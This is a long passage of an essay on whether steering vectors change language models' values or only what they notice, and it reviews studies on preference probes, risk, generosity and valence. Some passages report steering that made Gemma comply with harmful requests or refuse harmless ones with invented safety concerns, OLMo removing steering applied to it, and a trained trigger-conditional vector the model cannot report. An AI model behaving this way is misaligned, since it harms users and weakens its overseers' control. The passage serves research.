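- Defer: cost of deferring

Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed case and 0.5 for deferring. A model that gives a case a probability of 0.3 then faces an expected penalty of 0.7 for flagging it, 1.2 for not flagging it and 0.5 for deferring, so it should defer. Yamin and colleagues used a logit model to infer the penalties that best explained each model's decisions. This method recovers only ratios, such as how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm, because doubling all the penalties along with the noise leaves the predictions unchanged.

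With these fitted costs and the probabilities the models had given, the best action matched the models' ordinary decisions in 61% to 82% of cases. The researchers then told the models which costs to use. The fitted ratios usually moved in the right direction, but some fell short of the target or overshot it, and a minority moved the wrong way.

The most useful result for steering came when the researchers tried to change only the models' beliefs by putting the correct probability in the prompt. The models began to defer less, as if deferring had also become more costly. Predictions that changed only the beliefs had a weak negative correlation (−0.26) with how much the decisions improved. Predictions that also changed the costs had a correlation of 0.75, partly because the researchers had fitted the new costs to the same decisions. So an intervention on one part of a decision can also change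 another part.

Yamin and colleagues steered only with prompts, but an engineer could apply their method to the environment vector. With the vector on, the assistant would estimate the probability that B's figures are true and, in separate runs, choose suppliers at many different prices. If steering leaves that probability unchanged but raises the fitted value of a kilogram from $2 to $4, distrust of the catalogue can't explain the earlier choice of A. The fit would still recover only the product of weight and salience, as the earlier formula shows.

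The vector would also be on while the assistant states its probability, so it could distort that answer without changing the belief that guides the assistant's orders. In the medical experiments, random errors of about 10% in the stated probabilities barely changed the cost ratios, but an error that always favours B wouldn't average out in the same way.

### A direction that tracks what a model prefers

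Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, searched two models for an internal representation of how much the model likes a task. They gave Google's Gemma-3-27B and the larger Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks and let each model choose which to complete. The 6,000 tasks included real user requests, competition mathematics and requests for help with crimes. The researchers used these choices to fit a utility for each task.

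They then trained a linear probe, a formula that predicts a task's utility from the model's activations:

predicted utility = w·x + b

Here x is the residual stream at the end of the user's message, and w is a list of weights that the researchers call the preference vector. On tasks the probe hadn't seen, its predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When they left a whole topic out of the training data and tested the probe on it, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87.

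A probe could predict many of a model's choices without detecting anything evaluative. If the model likes mathematics, for example, the probe might only be detecting mathematics. So Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe on the output of a text encoder, a model that represents a text's subject matter as numbers. The second probe's predictions were less accurate. The preference vector also tracked changes in the model's preferences. After the prompt "you adore cheese", the original probe gave higher scores to tasks about cheese, and the changes in its scores closely matched the changes in the model's choices.

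The most informative test used a character who enjoys cruelty. The researchers paired 500 harmful requests with harmless versions on the same topics and supplied a reply that carried out each request. They then subtracted the average score of the harmless versions from that of the harmful ones:

| Harmful score minus harmless score | Default assistant | Cruel character |
|---|---|---|
| Preference vector in Gemma | −4.52 | +1.15 |
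| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The requests and replies were the same in both columns, but Gemma's activations scored the harmful ones higher when it was playing someone who would prefer them. The encoder's scores didn't reverse when it was given the same persona prompt. This is good evidence that the direction encodes how favourable a task is to the current character. However, the reversal was less general than the table suggests, because in Qwen, and in both models at the end of the user's message, the gap shrank without changing sign.

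### Steering a model's choice between tasks

To test whether the direction affects choices, the researchers added it to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. In Gemma, the chance of choosing the first task rose from about 0.01 at the strongest negative setting to 0.99 at the strongest positive one. A random direction of the same size had no effect. Steering worked almost as well when Gemma was playing other characters, and it could make the cruel character choose a harmless task over a harmful one.

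These figures come from pushing two tasks in opposite directions. Steering one task alone had about half the effect. When both tasks were harmless, lowering one task's score could reliably stop Gemma from choosing it, but raising the score made Gemma only a little more likely to choose it, perhaps because Gemma already rated most harmless tasks highly. The researchers chose the range of steering strengths after seeing the results.

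The earlier write-up of this project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, reported that steering shifted choices by only about 17%, even though the experiment used pairs on which Gemma was undecided. The preference vector came from layer 31, where it predicted choices best. Gilg and colleagues later found that steering worked mainly between layers 17 and 26, which may explain most of the difference.

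The probe predicted preferences better in Qwen than in Gemma, but steering hardly worked. Across six layers, it shifted choices by at most 6 percentage points, and even at up to 40 times the strength it never shifted them by more than 17 points. The pilot used only ten pairs of tasks. Qwen also sends each token through a selection of specialised subnetworks, which may make steering harder.

Even Gemma doesn't seem to depend on the direction. Removing it from the activations left 98% to 99% of choices unchanged, while removing a random direction changed more choices. The model may represent its preferences in several places, so that losing one makes little difference. If so, steering can control a choice through a representation the model doesn't depend on.

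Noise can't explain why Gemma's choices reversed. Steering probably didn't just push Gemma towards one answer letter either, because the researchers ran every pair in both orders and steered the tasks' own tokens. In a separate experiment, they copied activations from the end of one prompt into another prompt with the tasks in the opposite order. Doing this at layers 28 to 34 flipped most choices, so Gemma seems to settle its choice after the layers where steering works best.

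Salience is harder to rule out, and Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence doesn't do so. If the vector only amplified Gemma's existing attitudes, it should have made the default assistant avoid harmful tasks more firmly, but it made the assistant choose them. The vector might still only make a task stand out, if Gemma tends to complete whichever task stands out most. The researchers could test this by asking Gemma to choose a task to skip. If the vector only makes a task stand out, Gemma should choose to skip that task, but if the vector raises the task's rating, Gemma should skip the other one.

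### Raising a rating and changing the standard

Even if the preference vector raises how good a task seems to Gemma, that wouldn't mean Gemma's values had changed. An examiner can pass a failing essay by giving it 20 extra marks, or by changing the marking scheme so that originality counts for more than spelling. Only the new scheme changes how every other essay is marked.

The same difference arises in the paper order, where the unsteered assistant gave A a burden of 120 and B one of 128. Doubling the value of a kilogram from $2 to $4 made it buy from B, but taking 10 off B's burden would have the same effect. In the next order, A charges $100 for a product that accounts for 4 kg, and B charges $98 for one that accounts for 7 kg:

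| | A's burden | B's burden | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 108 | 112 | A |
| 10 off B's burden | 108 | 102 | B |
| Double the value of a kilogram | 116 | 126 | A |

The bonus makes the assistant buy the dirtier product because it favours B whatever B is selling. Gilg and colleagues' steering worked the same way. They could boost whichever task they chose, harmful or harmless, but nothing in the steering experiment changed what makes a task attractive to Gemma. The cruel persona prompt did change this, reordering Gemma's preferences across thousands of tasks that the prompt did not mention. The preference vector tracked many of those changes.

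There is also a mathematical reason why adding a vector may fail to change a standard. Suppose that later layers rate each option with a fixed linear formula, w·x. If the engineer adds the same vector v to both options, the difference between their ratings is

w·(x_A + v) − w·(x_B + v) = w·x_A − w·x_B

The vector v cancels, so the assistant's choice stays the same. The vector can change the standard only if later layers use it as a setting, for instance by multiplying emissions by a larger number whenever v is present. Attention and feed-forward layers can multiply in this way, but finding a direction with a linear probe doesn't show that they do so for that direction.

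When Gilg and colleagues added the preference vector at every token, Gemma's behaviour looked more like a general rise in ratings than a new set of priorities. Its compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 65%. Steering in the opposite direction made it refuse harmless requests and justify this with invented safety concerns. Positive steering made Gemma's answers crueller when it was playing the cruel character, but didn't make the default assistant measurably more evil. So the effect depended on the standards of the character Gemma was already playing.

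An engineer could test whether the environment vector changes the standard the assistant uses by adding it only while the assistant reads the instruction to choose a supplier, and turning it off before the catalogue appears. The vector then can't raise any supplier's rating directly. If the assistant still ranks new products more by their emissions, the vector has changed how the assistant judges products, either by giving emissions more weight or by making them more salient.

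### Steering attitudes to risk

A risk preference is a standard in this sense, because it affects how someone judges every gamble. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, tried to change it in Gemma-2-9B, a smaller Google model. The model made 3,000 choices between gambles that paid $0, $50 or $100 with different probabilities. After each choice, the researchers replaced the gamble it had rejected with a new one. They inferred its preferences from the gambles it chose most often.

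The researchers then recorded the model's activations while it judged how appealing each gamble was, and found the direction that best predicted these preferences. They tested the direction on four different choices, such as an 80% chance of $4,000 against a certain $3,000. Adding it made the model favour the gambles more, and subtracting it made the model favour them less. A vector made by contrasting words such as "danger" and "gamble" with words such as "safety" and "caution" had little effect, so bringing the subject of risk to mind wasn't enough to change these choices much.

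The model may have changed how much it values additional money. Suppose the choice is between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. Someone who values every dollar equally compares $3,200 with $3,000 and takes the gamble. Someone who values each extra dollar less than the one before might value money by its square root. The gamble is then worth 0.8 × √4,000, or about 50.6, and the certain amount is worth √3,000, or about 54.8, so this person takes the certain amount.

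Noise could also explain part of the effect. Making the model's choices more random would make it accept more of the gambles it usually refuses and refuse more of those it usually accepts, and making them less random would do the reverse. The researchers could separate noise from a change in preference by varying the certain amount offered instead of a gamble until the model is indifferent between the two. That amount is the gamble's certainty equivalent, which works as its exchange rate with money. Zhu and colleagues asked for certainty equivalents to make another steering vector, but they measured the effect of steering by how likely the model was to choose each gamble.

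A third possibility is that steering changes how risky things seem. Someone who sees less danger will take more risks without liking risk any better. The same vectors changed the model's ratings of how risky 150 activities were, including bungee jumping and cheating in an exam. In one example, positive steering led the model to call stealing a cable television connection "a slightly more minor offense" than some other thefts. The gambles state their odds, which leaves less room for false beliefs about the risk, but steering might still lead the model to treat a 20% chance of getting nothing as a smaller threat.

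Steering affected the ratings most at layer 8 of 42 and the choices most at layer 39. The researchers think this fits with perception coming before decision. But a direction that works so close to the output could also be making one answer letter more likely, whichever option it labels. In their sample prompt, the gamble is option A and the certain amount is option B, so they would need to swap the two to rule this out.

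### Sharing with others

Economists often study generosity with the dictator game, in which one player divides some money and the other has to accept the result. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, discuss earlier work by Cook and colleagues that estimated how much language models dislike inequality from divisions of this kind. A standard formula for a player who has more than the other is

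utility = own money − β × (own money − other player's money)

Suppose a model can keep $8 of $10 or split the money equally. If β is 0.4, keeping $8 gives it a utility of 8 − 0.4 × 6, or 5.6. This is more than the 5 it gets from an equal split, so it keeps the $8. If steering raises β to 0.6, keeping $8 is worth only 4.4, so the model splits the money equally.

The same split could result from a vector that only made the word "share" more salient. Researchers could test this by varying how much the other player receives for each dollar the model gives up. If the other player receives $3, a model that is ahead should give whenever β is above 0.25. If the other player receives only 50 cents, β has to be above 0.67. A model that gives equally often in both cases isn't weighing the other player's gain against its own loss.

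Generosity is harder to measure when the results of a choice come later. Suppose a model can put $10 into a common fund and get $15 back in a later round. A selfish model that counts future money at 60% of its value values the $15 at $9, so it keeps its $10. If steering makes it count future money at 80%, it values the $15 at $12 and contributes. The model looks more generous because other players benefit, but steering has only made it more patient.

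Abels and colleagues therefore estimate preferences and decision habits together. They gave language models 24 profiles of priorities and had them play three games about public goods, a shared disaster and a common resource. Their statistical model fits weights for the player's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. It also accounts for impatience, short-sighted planning, repeating earlier moves and random lapses, because otherwise poor planning could be misread as selfishness.

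They also estimated preferences from 15 standard tests outside the games. Those estimates didn't consistently predict how the models played, but preferences fitted to one game had some predictive value in the others. They changed the models' priorities with prompts, not steering, but the same problem applies to a steering vector for "generosity". If the vector makes a model give away more in a dictator game, that is weak evidence of what the model will do when generosity conflicts with several other goals.

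### Compatible and opposed values

A change in one of a person's values may affect others. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged human values in a circle, with compatible values such as caring for others and concern for justice close together, and values that tend to conflict on opposite sides. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested whether steering follows this arrangement. They used a version with 20 values, each 18 degrees from the next, and took the predicted similarity of two values to be

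similarity = cos(18° × number of steps between them)

This gives about 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites.

Researchers made a steering vector for each value and measured its effect on questions about all the others. Each question had one answer that expressed a value and one that was neutral towards it. With vectors made from contrasts between activations, values close to the target generally gained more than distant ones. With vectors optimised directly to produce the right answers, this pattern was weak in Qwen and tended to reverse in Llama.

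An engineer who tested only the targeted value in Qwen would see little difference between the two kinds of vector. Ordinary difference-in-means steering raised the share of answers expressing that value by 11.7 percentage points, and one of the optimised methods raised it by 9.6.

The pattern concerns relative effects, because Abootorabi and colleagues adjusted for how strongly each vector worked overall and how easily each value moved. Suppose steering towards achievement raised power by 8 points and humility by 2, and the average rise was 5. After the first adjustment, the figures are +3 and −3. Humility now counts as suppressed, although the model chose humble answers more often than before. The unadjusted figure for humility would have to fall to show that the model had traded humility for achievement.

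Association could also produce the circle, since texts about achievement often mention power and seldom mention humility. Rewording all the questions and answers left the similarities between vectors largely unchanged, so particular words probably aren't responsible, but shared subject matter might be. Noise is a poor explanation, because random choices wouldn't favour neighbouring values. The questions also attach no drawback to any answer, so they can't measure how much of one value the model would give up for another.

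There is more direct evidence that salience plays a part. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) steered six models along directions for values such as equality and curiosity. Steering made the models more likely to choose the option that fitted the value, but also more likely to judge an event relevant to that value. A model that sees equality at stake in more situations will choose the equal option more often even if equality matters no more to it than before. A further test could use only choices where the model recognises, even without steering, that equality is at stake. If steering still changed those choices, a difference in what the model notices would be a less likely explanation.

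Steering towards a value can also make a model more obedient. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2025) compared vectors made from replies in which a model expressed a value spontaneously with vectors made from replies in which a prompt had told it to hold that value. On a questionnaire with a six-point scale, the spontaneous vectors raised scores by an average of 1.7 points and the prompted ones by 2.2. After the researchers removed the part that the two kinds of vector shared, the spontaneous vectors raised scores by only 0.5 points, while the prompted ones still raised them by 1.6. The remaining part of the prompted vectors mainly strengthened instruction following, and even affected how the models responded to jailbreaks.

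Han and colleagues also used dilemmas in which two values conflict. Another model compared the steered and unsteered replies and judged which expressed the target value better. This test is closer to a trade-off than a questionnaire is, but a model can express a value warmly without giving up much for it.

Their result matters to an engineer who makes an environment vector by telling a model that it cares about nature and recording its activations. The vector might partly encode a readiness to follow instructions. If so, the assistant might pay $4 per kilogram for an office whose instructions mention sustainability, but only $1 for an office that tells it to save money. The engineer would have to measure the exchange rate under both sets of instructions, because either measurement alone could be misleading about what the vector does.

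## Persistence in other contexts, in later choices and after steering stops

Under the working definition, a value has changed only if its new weight persists across situations. If the steered assistant pays up to $4 to avoid a kilogram of carbon dioxide when it buys paper, but nothing when it books a courier, it hasn't come to value lower emissions. Persistence can also mean that the preference continues in later choices, after the engineer turns the vector off, or that the engineer makes the steering permanent. Each kind of persistence can occur without the others. For example, a vector could affect every purchase while it is on and have no effect afterwards, or it could be permanent and affect only paper purchases.

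### Other tasks and other wordings

Steering vectors often carry over badly to new contexts. In 2024, Tan and colleagues found that some behaviours barely responded to steering, that a vector with a good average effect could still push some answers the wrong way, and that vectors worked less well when the prompt changed. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause in a Llama 2 model, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality.

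The cause seems to be partly geometric. Braun found that a vector worked more reliably when the differences between the two examples in each contrasting pair pointed in similar directions. If the difference is (2, 0) for one pair and (0, 2) for another, the average is (1, 1), which points in neither direction. Braun also made vectors from seven types of prompt, which pointed in different directions but worked about equally well and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. So better examples may not help much if the model doesn't represent a behaviour along a straight line.

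If the environment vector works for paper but not for couriers, the steering hasn't given the assistant a general concern for emissions. But the model might still have such a concern, which the vector misses because the model represents pollution differently when the subject is transport.

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, made vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as a formal tone or rhyme, in two small models. They derived each vector from answers to general questions, then applied it while the model wrote emails and summaries. Many effects weakened, especially in summaries, although the vector for tweet style worked much better than before. Part of the gap may come from measurement, because the AI judges used different instructions and scales in the two settings. Adding several vectors at once also weakened their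 effects, which would matter to a company that wanted its assistant to be both green and thrifty. A steered value might carry over better than a steered style, but success on one task is still weak evidence of success on another.

Some vectors carry over to other contexts. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) covers vectors meant to make a model more likely to acknowledge, in its written reasoning, a cue in the prompt. In one of Google's Gemma models, vectors made with one kind of cue or one set of questions generally worked with others. In a Qwen model, the vectors had no clear effect, even though those made with different sets of questions pointed in moderately similar directions.

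We would expect Gemma's result if steering had made the model care more about being open, but also if it had made cues more prominent, since the model would then mention more of them. Under the working definition, a changed value must have broad effects, but a broad change in salience would have them too.

### How far a model's own preferences reach

A fair test of a steered preference would not require it to affect behaviour more than the model's existing preferences do. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured how well existing preferences predict other behaviour in five leading models. They asked each model which it preferred in every pairing of 72 entities that might receive a donation, and separately asked it to rank 36 of them. The two methods gave very similar orders, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. They then tested several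 other behaviours in new conversations that didn't mention these preferences.

| Behaviour | Relation to the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two entities to donate to | Correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 in all five models |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 entities | Correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 in all five |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less-preferred entities in all five (0.57 to 0.83) |
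| Answering reading questions to win money for an entity | More accurate for preferred entities in two models, less accurate in one, no clear relation in two |
| Solving multi-step problems with tools to win money for an entity | No relation found |

The models' preferences reliably affected what they recommended, but not how well they performed tasks. Even in the model with the clearest effect on reading questions, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least-preferred entities to 89.5% for the most-preferred. The tests with tools used only ten entities per model, so they could have missed a small effect.

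Advice about donations is also very close to the original question. A model that associates a charity with approving words will name it when asked for either a preference or advice, even if it has no aim that the charity's success would satisfy. Slama and colleagues think their results probably reflect learned associations of this kind. Another explanation they suggest is that training models to be helpful makes them work hard whoever benefits. If so, a model could work equally hard for everyone and still prefer some beneficiaries to others.

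Some evidence suggests that preferences can affect effort. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task earned a donation, how long models persisted depended on who would receive it. Slama and colleagues suggest using steering to find out whether preferences cause such differences. An engineer could steer a model towards one charity and check whether it then solves more problems when they earn donations for that charity. This would be a harder test than asking for advice, because reading questions don't give the model a reason to praise the charity.

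Environmental preferences in particular may not carry over to other contexts. When Abels and colleagues inferred models' priorities from standard one-off questions, every model appeared to give the environment a high weight, but the weights they inferred from games with several rounds were much lower. An engineer who tests the environment vector with the standard questions could therefore greatly overestimate how much the assistant will pay for cleaner air when it also has to keep to a budget and deal with other departments.

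### Two meaningless zones

The best evidence on what happens after steering stops comes from *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026). They made a vector for valence, or how good or bad a state is, from short first-person passages about positive states such as relief and negative ones such as dread, and removed directions along which neutral passages also varied a lot. They used the vector to make one of two arbitrary places more or less attractive.

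In each session, the model "visits" two zones with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each and writes a few sentences about its experience each time. The researchers add the valence vector only during visits to one zone, picked at random. Then they turn steering off and ask the model which zone it wants to continue in.

To measure the strength of the preference, they compare the probabilities of the two names:

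margin = log P(steered zone) − log P(other zone)

A margin of 0 means the model is equally likely to name either zone. In OLMo-2-32B, the open model studied most closely, more positive steering raised the margin and more negative steering lowered it.

Steering could affect a later choice just by changing what the model wrote earlier. Under negative steering, OLMo described one zone as terrifying and full of dread, and those words were still in the conversation when it had to choose. Berg and Kaiser call this route the text channel. To measure it, they had the model reprocess the whole conversation with steering off, and the words alone still affected the choice.

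The other possible route is the KV cache, which holds the results of processing the earlier visits. Steering changes these results as well as the words. Berg and Kaiser took the margin with the original cache and subtracted the margin after reprocessing the same text, so any difference must come from what the cache retained. This effect, which they call the hidden-state channel, also moved OLMo's choices in the direction of the steering.

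This comparison still used text that the model had written under steering, so the cache may have had an effect only because it matched the text. In a second design, the model wrote every description without steering. The researchers then fed the finished text back through the model and added the vector only while the model processed the visits to one zone. The effect was about as large as before.

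In one of these sessions, OLMo had described one zone as warm and inviting and the other as sterile. Without steering, the model was about 6 times as likely to name the inviting zone as the other (a margin of 1.78). With positive steering in the cache, it was about 34 times as likely (a margin of 3.53). The model named the inviting zone both times, so steering strengthened a preference that the descriptions had already created. The researchers chose the steered zone at random, so such differences between descriptions average out across many sessions.

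### What the controls rule out

Random vectors of the same size had much smaller effects. In the models where valence had a clear effect, vectors for indoor and outdoor, large and small, and fast and slow also had much smaller effects. In most models, steering still worked when the model didn't describe the zones and each visit consisted of the zone's name and an empty reply.

The most useful control for salience was to ask which zone the model would rather avoid. A model that names whichever zone stands out should name the steered zone in answer to both this question and the original one. Instead, positive steering made models less likely to name it as the one to avoid, in every model where the original question had shown an effect. Gilg and colleagues' work on preferences between tasks still lacks a similar test, in which a model would have to choose a task to skip.

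Negative steering is also hard to explain by salience alone. A frightening place stands out at least as much as a pleasant one, yet the models became less likely to choose it. However, some other concept vectors shifted choices the same way whether the researchers added or subtracted them, which looks more like a reaction to steering itself.

To check whether steering had damaged the models' memory of the zones, the researchers also asked them to repeat the first passage about a zone word for word. As steering got stronger, accuracy stayed roughly constant in five models but fell in Gemma-3-27B and Mistral-Small-24B. So in most models, the cache retained something that affected the choice without making the model worse at repeating what it had read.

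The hidden-state effect was robust in five of the seven models, the exceptions being Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. When Berg and Kaiser combined the answers about continuing and avoiding, the valence direction had a stronger effect than any of 24 random directions in all seven models. But in Qwen3-32B this depended entirely on the question about avoiding, and in Gemma-3-27B the effect shrank at the highest steering strengths.

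They also separated the cache's keys from its values. A key helps determine how strongly later tokens draw on an earlier one, and a value is the information they receive from it. In Llama-3.1-8B, most of the effect came through the keys, as might be expected if steering changes salience. In Qwen3-14B it came mostly through the values, and in OLMo both contributed. So the same behaviour can come from different mechanisms, and preferences can't be located in the same part of the cache in every model.

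### A better place or a new aim

The zone experiments show that steering can affect choices made after it stops, through something other than visible words. A further experiment by Berg and Kaiser suggests an explanation other than the model having acquired a lasting desire.

In another version, someone called Maya made the visits. The model read about her experiences in each zone, with steering on for one of the zones, and then chose a zone for itself. Steering during Maya's visits moved the model's choice about as much as steering during its own. The ratio of the effect of her visits to the effect of the model's own was 1.08 in OLMo, 1.01 in Qwen2.5-32B and 0.99 in Llama-3.1-8B. With other wordings of the final question, the ratio ranged from 0.64 to 1.22, but no model was consistently affected more by its own visits.

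In another version, Maya and the model both visited the zones in the same conversation. This time, the model's own visits counted somewhat more towards its own choice, and Maya's counted more towards its prediction of her choice. The model was also asked about Sam, who had never been to either zone. Steering affected its predictions about Sam at least as much as it affected its own choices.

Sam has no memories of the zones that would make him prefer one. If the model still predicts that he will choose the steered zone, it seems to be treating the zone as good for anyone. Berg and Kaiser reach a similar conclusion, that the steered state mainly becomes a value of the zone. Similarly, a person who hears that a friend had a wonderful time in Lisbon could now want to go there, but they already wanted to have a good time and would give up no more for one than before.

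The predictions about Sam don't prove that the model's aims stayed the same, because people often expect others to share their desires. A man who has just fallen in love with sailing may assume that Sam would like it too. But the simpler explanation is that steering gave the model no new aim. The model still tends to choose places that it represents as good, and steering changed which place that was.

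OLMo's training history fits this explanation. Its developers released versions from several stages of training, and Berg and Kaiser gave the same conversations to each. In the base model, which had only learned to predict text, steering hardly affected the choice of zone. The effect was still small after training on example replies. It grew mainly during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred reply more likely than the other. Yet the valence vector was nearly the same at every stage.

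So OLMo could already represent good and bad states before preference training, but those representations had little effect on its choices until the training connected them. That changed the standard by which the model chooses, which is closer to a change in values than anything the steering did. Berg and Kaiser suggest that the model learned to associate positive representations with the replies people prefer. They point out that this needn't count against the model having a stake in its states, because animals also learn such connections from reward.

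Suppose the engineer adds a vector while the purchasing assistant reads about Supplier B, then stops steering and finds that the assistant still buys from B an hour later. The cache may have preserved a higher opinion of B rather than a concern for emissions. To find out, the engineer could introduce a Supplier C after steering stops, with the same price as B but lower emissions. The assistant should switch to C if it still cares about emissions, but may well stay with B if it has kept only a good opinion of B. Choosing between toner suppliers it has never encountered would be a harder test, because it would have no stored opinion of them.

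### When the model can turn steering off

Berg and Kaiser also let OLMo remove the steering. The model first replied normally, then wrote two replies while steered. The researchers described the steering to it only as an adjustment to its processing. They then gave it three tools, to apply the adjustment, clear it or record a note, and asked it eight times how things were going. From the second time on, they steered it unless it used a tool to change this.

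| Steering | Share of turns on which OLMo removed it |
|---|---|
| Negative, full strength | About 35% |
| Negative, half strength | About 21% |
| Positive | 4–5% |
| Random direction | About 7% |

OLMo therefore wasn't just removing anything unusual. It removed negative steering more often when the steering was stronger, sometimes in the same reply in which it denied having any experiences. But it didn't clearly seek out positive steering. On the first, unsteered offer, it applied the strongest positive vector in 13.5% of conversations, compared with 10% when its earlier replies had not been steered, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

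This is weaker evidence about persistence than the zone experiments, because the vector was usually on while the model decided whether to remove it. The model could also read what it had written under steering, and the researchers tested only OLMo. Association might explain part of the result, since people often write about resetting something when they are frustrated with it. Giving the model a tool that resets an unrelated printer would test this. If negative steering makes the model use that tool as often as the one that removes the vector, the model isn't trying to get rid of the steering.

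If OLMo really was trying to escape, that would be good evidence that a negative state can motivate it. It still wouldn't show that steering had given it a new aim, because it may already have wanted to avoid such states, just as a walker who stops to take a stone out of a shoe already wanted comfortable feet.

### Making the vector permanent

An engineer can make steering last as long as the model does by writing the vector into the weights. Many parts of a neural network multiply their input by a table of weights, W, and add a fixed list of numbers, b, called a bias. As *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out, a steering vector can be part of the bias:

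W·h + b + a·v = W·h + (b + a·v)

If the bias is (1, 0, 2) and the engineer would have added (6, −2, 0) at every token, a new bias of (7, −2, 2) has exactly the same effect. If that part of the network has no bias, the engineer can add one. The equivalence holds only when the engineer adds the same vector at every token, so it doesn't apply to the zone experiments, where the engineer steers only some tokens. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) extends the comparison to steering that depends on the input, where the choice of which part of a layer to steer matters much more.

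This makes it hard to use duration to separate values from salience. As with Beckmann and Butlin's comparison of steering and fine-tuning, the same calculations should be judged the same way, whether the environment vector is stored in the weights or an engineer adds it by hand. If the vector only makes pollution salient, storing it in the weights only makes that salience permanent. Storing the wedding vector in GPT-2-XL's biases, for example, would not convince anyone that the model had come to value weddings.

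Ordinary training sometimes produces something much like a steering vector. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Gemma model to take either the risky or the safe option in various situations, without labelling the options. When asked, the model then described itself as risky or safe. They trained only a small addition to one layer, and examined what it added to the activations. The additions lay along nearly the same line whether the model was reading a training example or an account of the Battle of Trafalgar. For the model trained to be safe, the tokens closest to this direction included "cautious" and "reductions", but also the seemingly unrelated "clarinet".

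Training a single steering vector, with the original weights fixed, worked about as well. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already had a general representation of risk, which many other parts of the network use, and that both methods find it. If so, a fixed vector can change both the model's pattern of choices and how it describes itself. But risk is also a topic, so this doesn't settle whether the model came to value taking risks or whether risk was just more salient whenever it answered.

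A fixed vector can produce conditional behaviour. Wang and colleagues trained a vector that made Gemma choose the risky option when the prompt contained a trigger and the safe option otherwise, though they added the same vector every time. The vector seemed to change how the last token attended to earlier text, so that it picked up the trigger when there was one. This worked on new examples like those in training, but the model couldn't report that it had a trigger. Turner's team had failed in 2023 to make GPT-2-XL follow a rule about what to say after the word "goose", but given this later result, their failure doesn't show that fixed vectors can only bring up topics.

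Fixed vectors can also produce much of the improvement that full training produces in mathematics. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train one fixed vector per layer, leaving the other weights unchanged. A Llama model's accuracy on school-level word problems rose from 1% to 70%, compared with 76% when they trained all its weights. They conclude that training mostly strengthens skills the model already has. This result is about ability, not values, but it removes one reason to think that a fixed vector's effects must be superficial, because it shows that a small change can have large and organised effects if the network already contains what those effects require.

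### Preference training as a steering vector

One paper goes further and claims that preference training is itself a kind of steering. According to Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, direct preference optimisation teaches models to behave as if they had certain values, without teaching them to believe in those values. Their argument starts from the last step of the network, which scores each possible token by multiplying the final activation h by a list of numbers for that token. If e₁ is the list for a preferred token and e₂ is the list for a rejected one, then

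log P(preferred) − log P(rejected) = h·(e₁ − e₂)

So training can favour the preferred token in this pair most directly by pushing h along e₁ − e₂, whatever the prompt.

Raina and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B in this way and compared its final activations before and after. The changes for different prompts pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.92 and 0.96 (1 means identical directions). Adding the average change to the original model made its replies more like those of the trained model. Subtracting it from the trained model nearly restored the original behaviour.

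The equation is correct, but it covers only one pair of tokens. Real replies contain many tokens, and each pair has its own direction. *MetaSteer* (2026) states the result more cautiously, as an approximation for small changes with a fixed pair. The experiments also focus mainly on the end of the network, where almost any training that changes the output must cause some change.

The zone experiments give a reason to doubt that preference training always works like this. Suppose it did nothing to OLMo except add a fixed vector d to the final activation. Let h₁ be the activation when the cache contains steering and h₂ the activation when it doesn't, and let e₁ and e₂ now belong to the names of the two zones. The effect of the steered cache on the margin would be

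(h₁ + d)·(e₁ − e₂) − (h₂ + d)·(e₁ − e₂) = (h₁ − h₂)·(e₁ − e₂)

If we ignore a rescaling step before the output and treat each zone's name as one token, the d cancels, so preference training should have left the effect unchanged. Instead, the effect grew markedly. A vector added earlier in the network could still explain the growth, because later layers might respond to it by giving valence more influence. But then the training would have done more than shift the output.

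Even where the claim is right, it doesn't follow that the model has no real values, because how a change is stored is a separate question from what it does. If a fixed vector makes a model weigh honesty against convenience in every situation, the model meets the working definition, however simple the vector is. Reversing the change by subtraction doesn't prove that the model never had the value. When Shih and colleagues undid a steering effect this way, they learned where in the network the effect depended on the vector.

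### Mr. B. and Johnny Cash

A patient in Amsterdam shows this more clearly than any language model. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes Mr. B., a 59-year-old man who had lived with obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. In 2006, surgeons implanted electrodes to stimulate his nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain involved in reward. His anxiety and compulsions decreased greatly over the following months.

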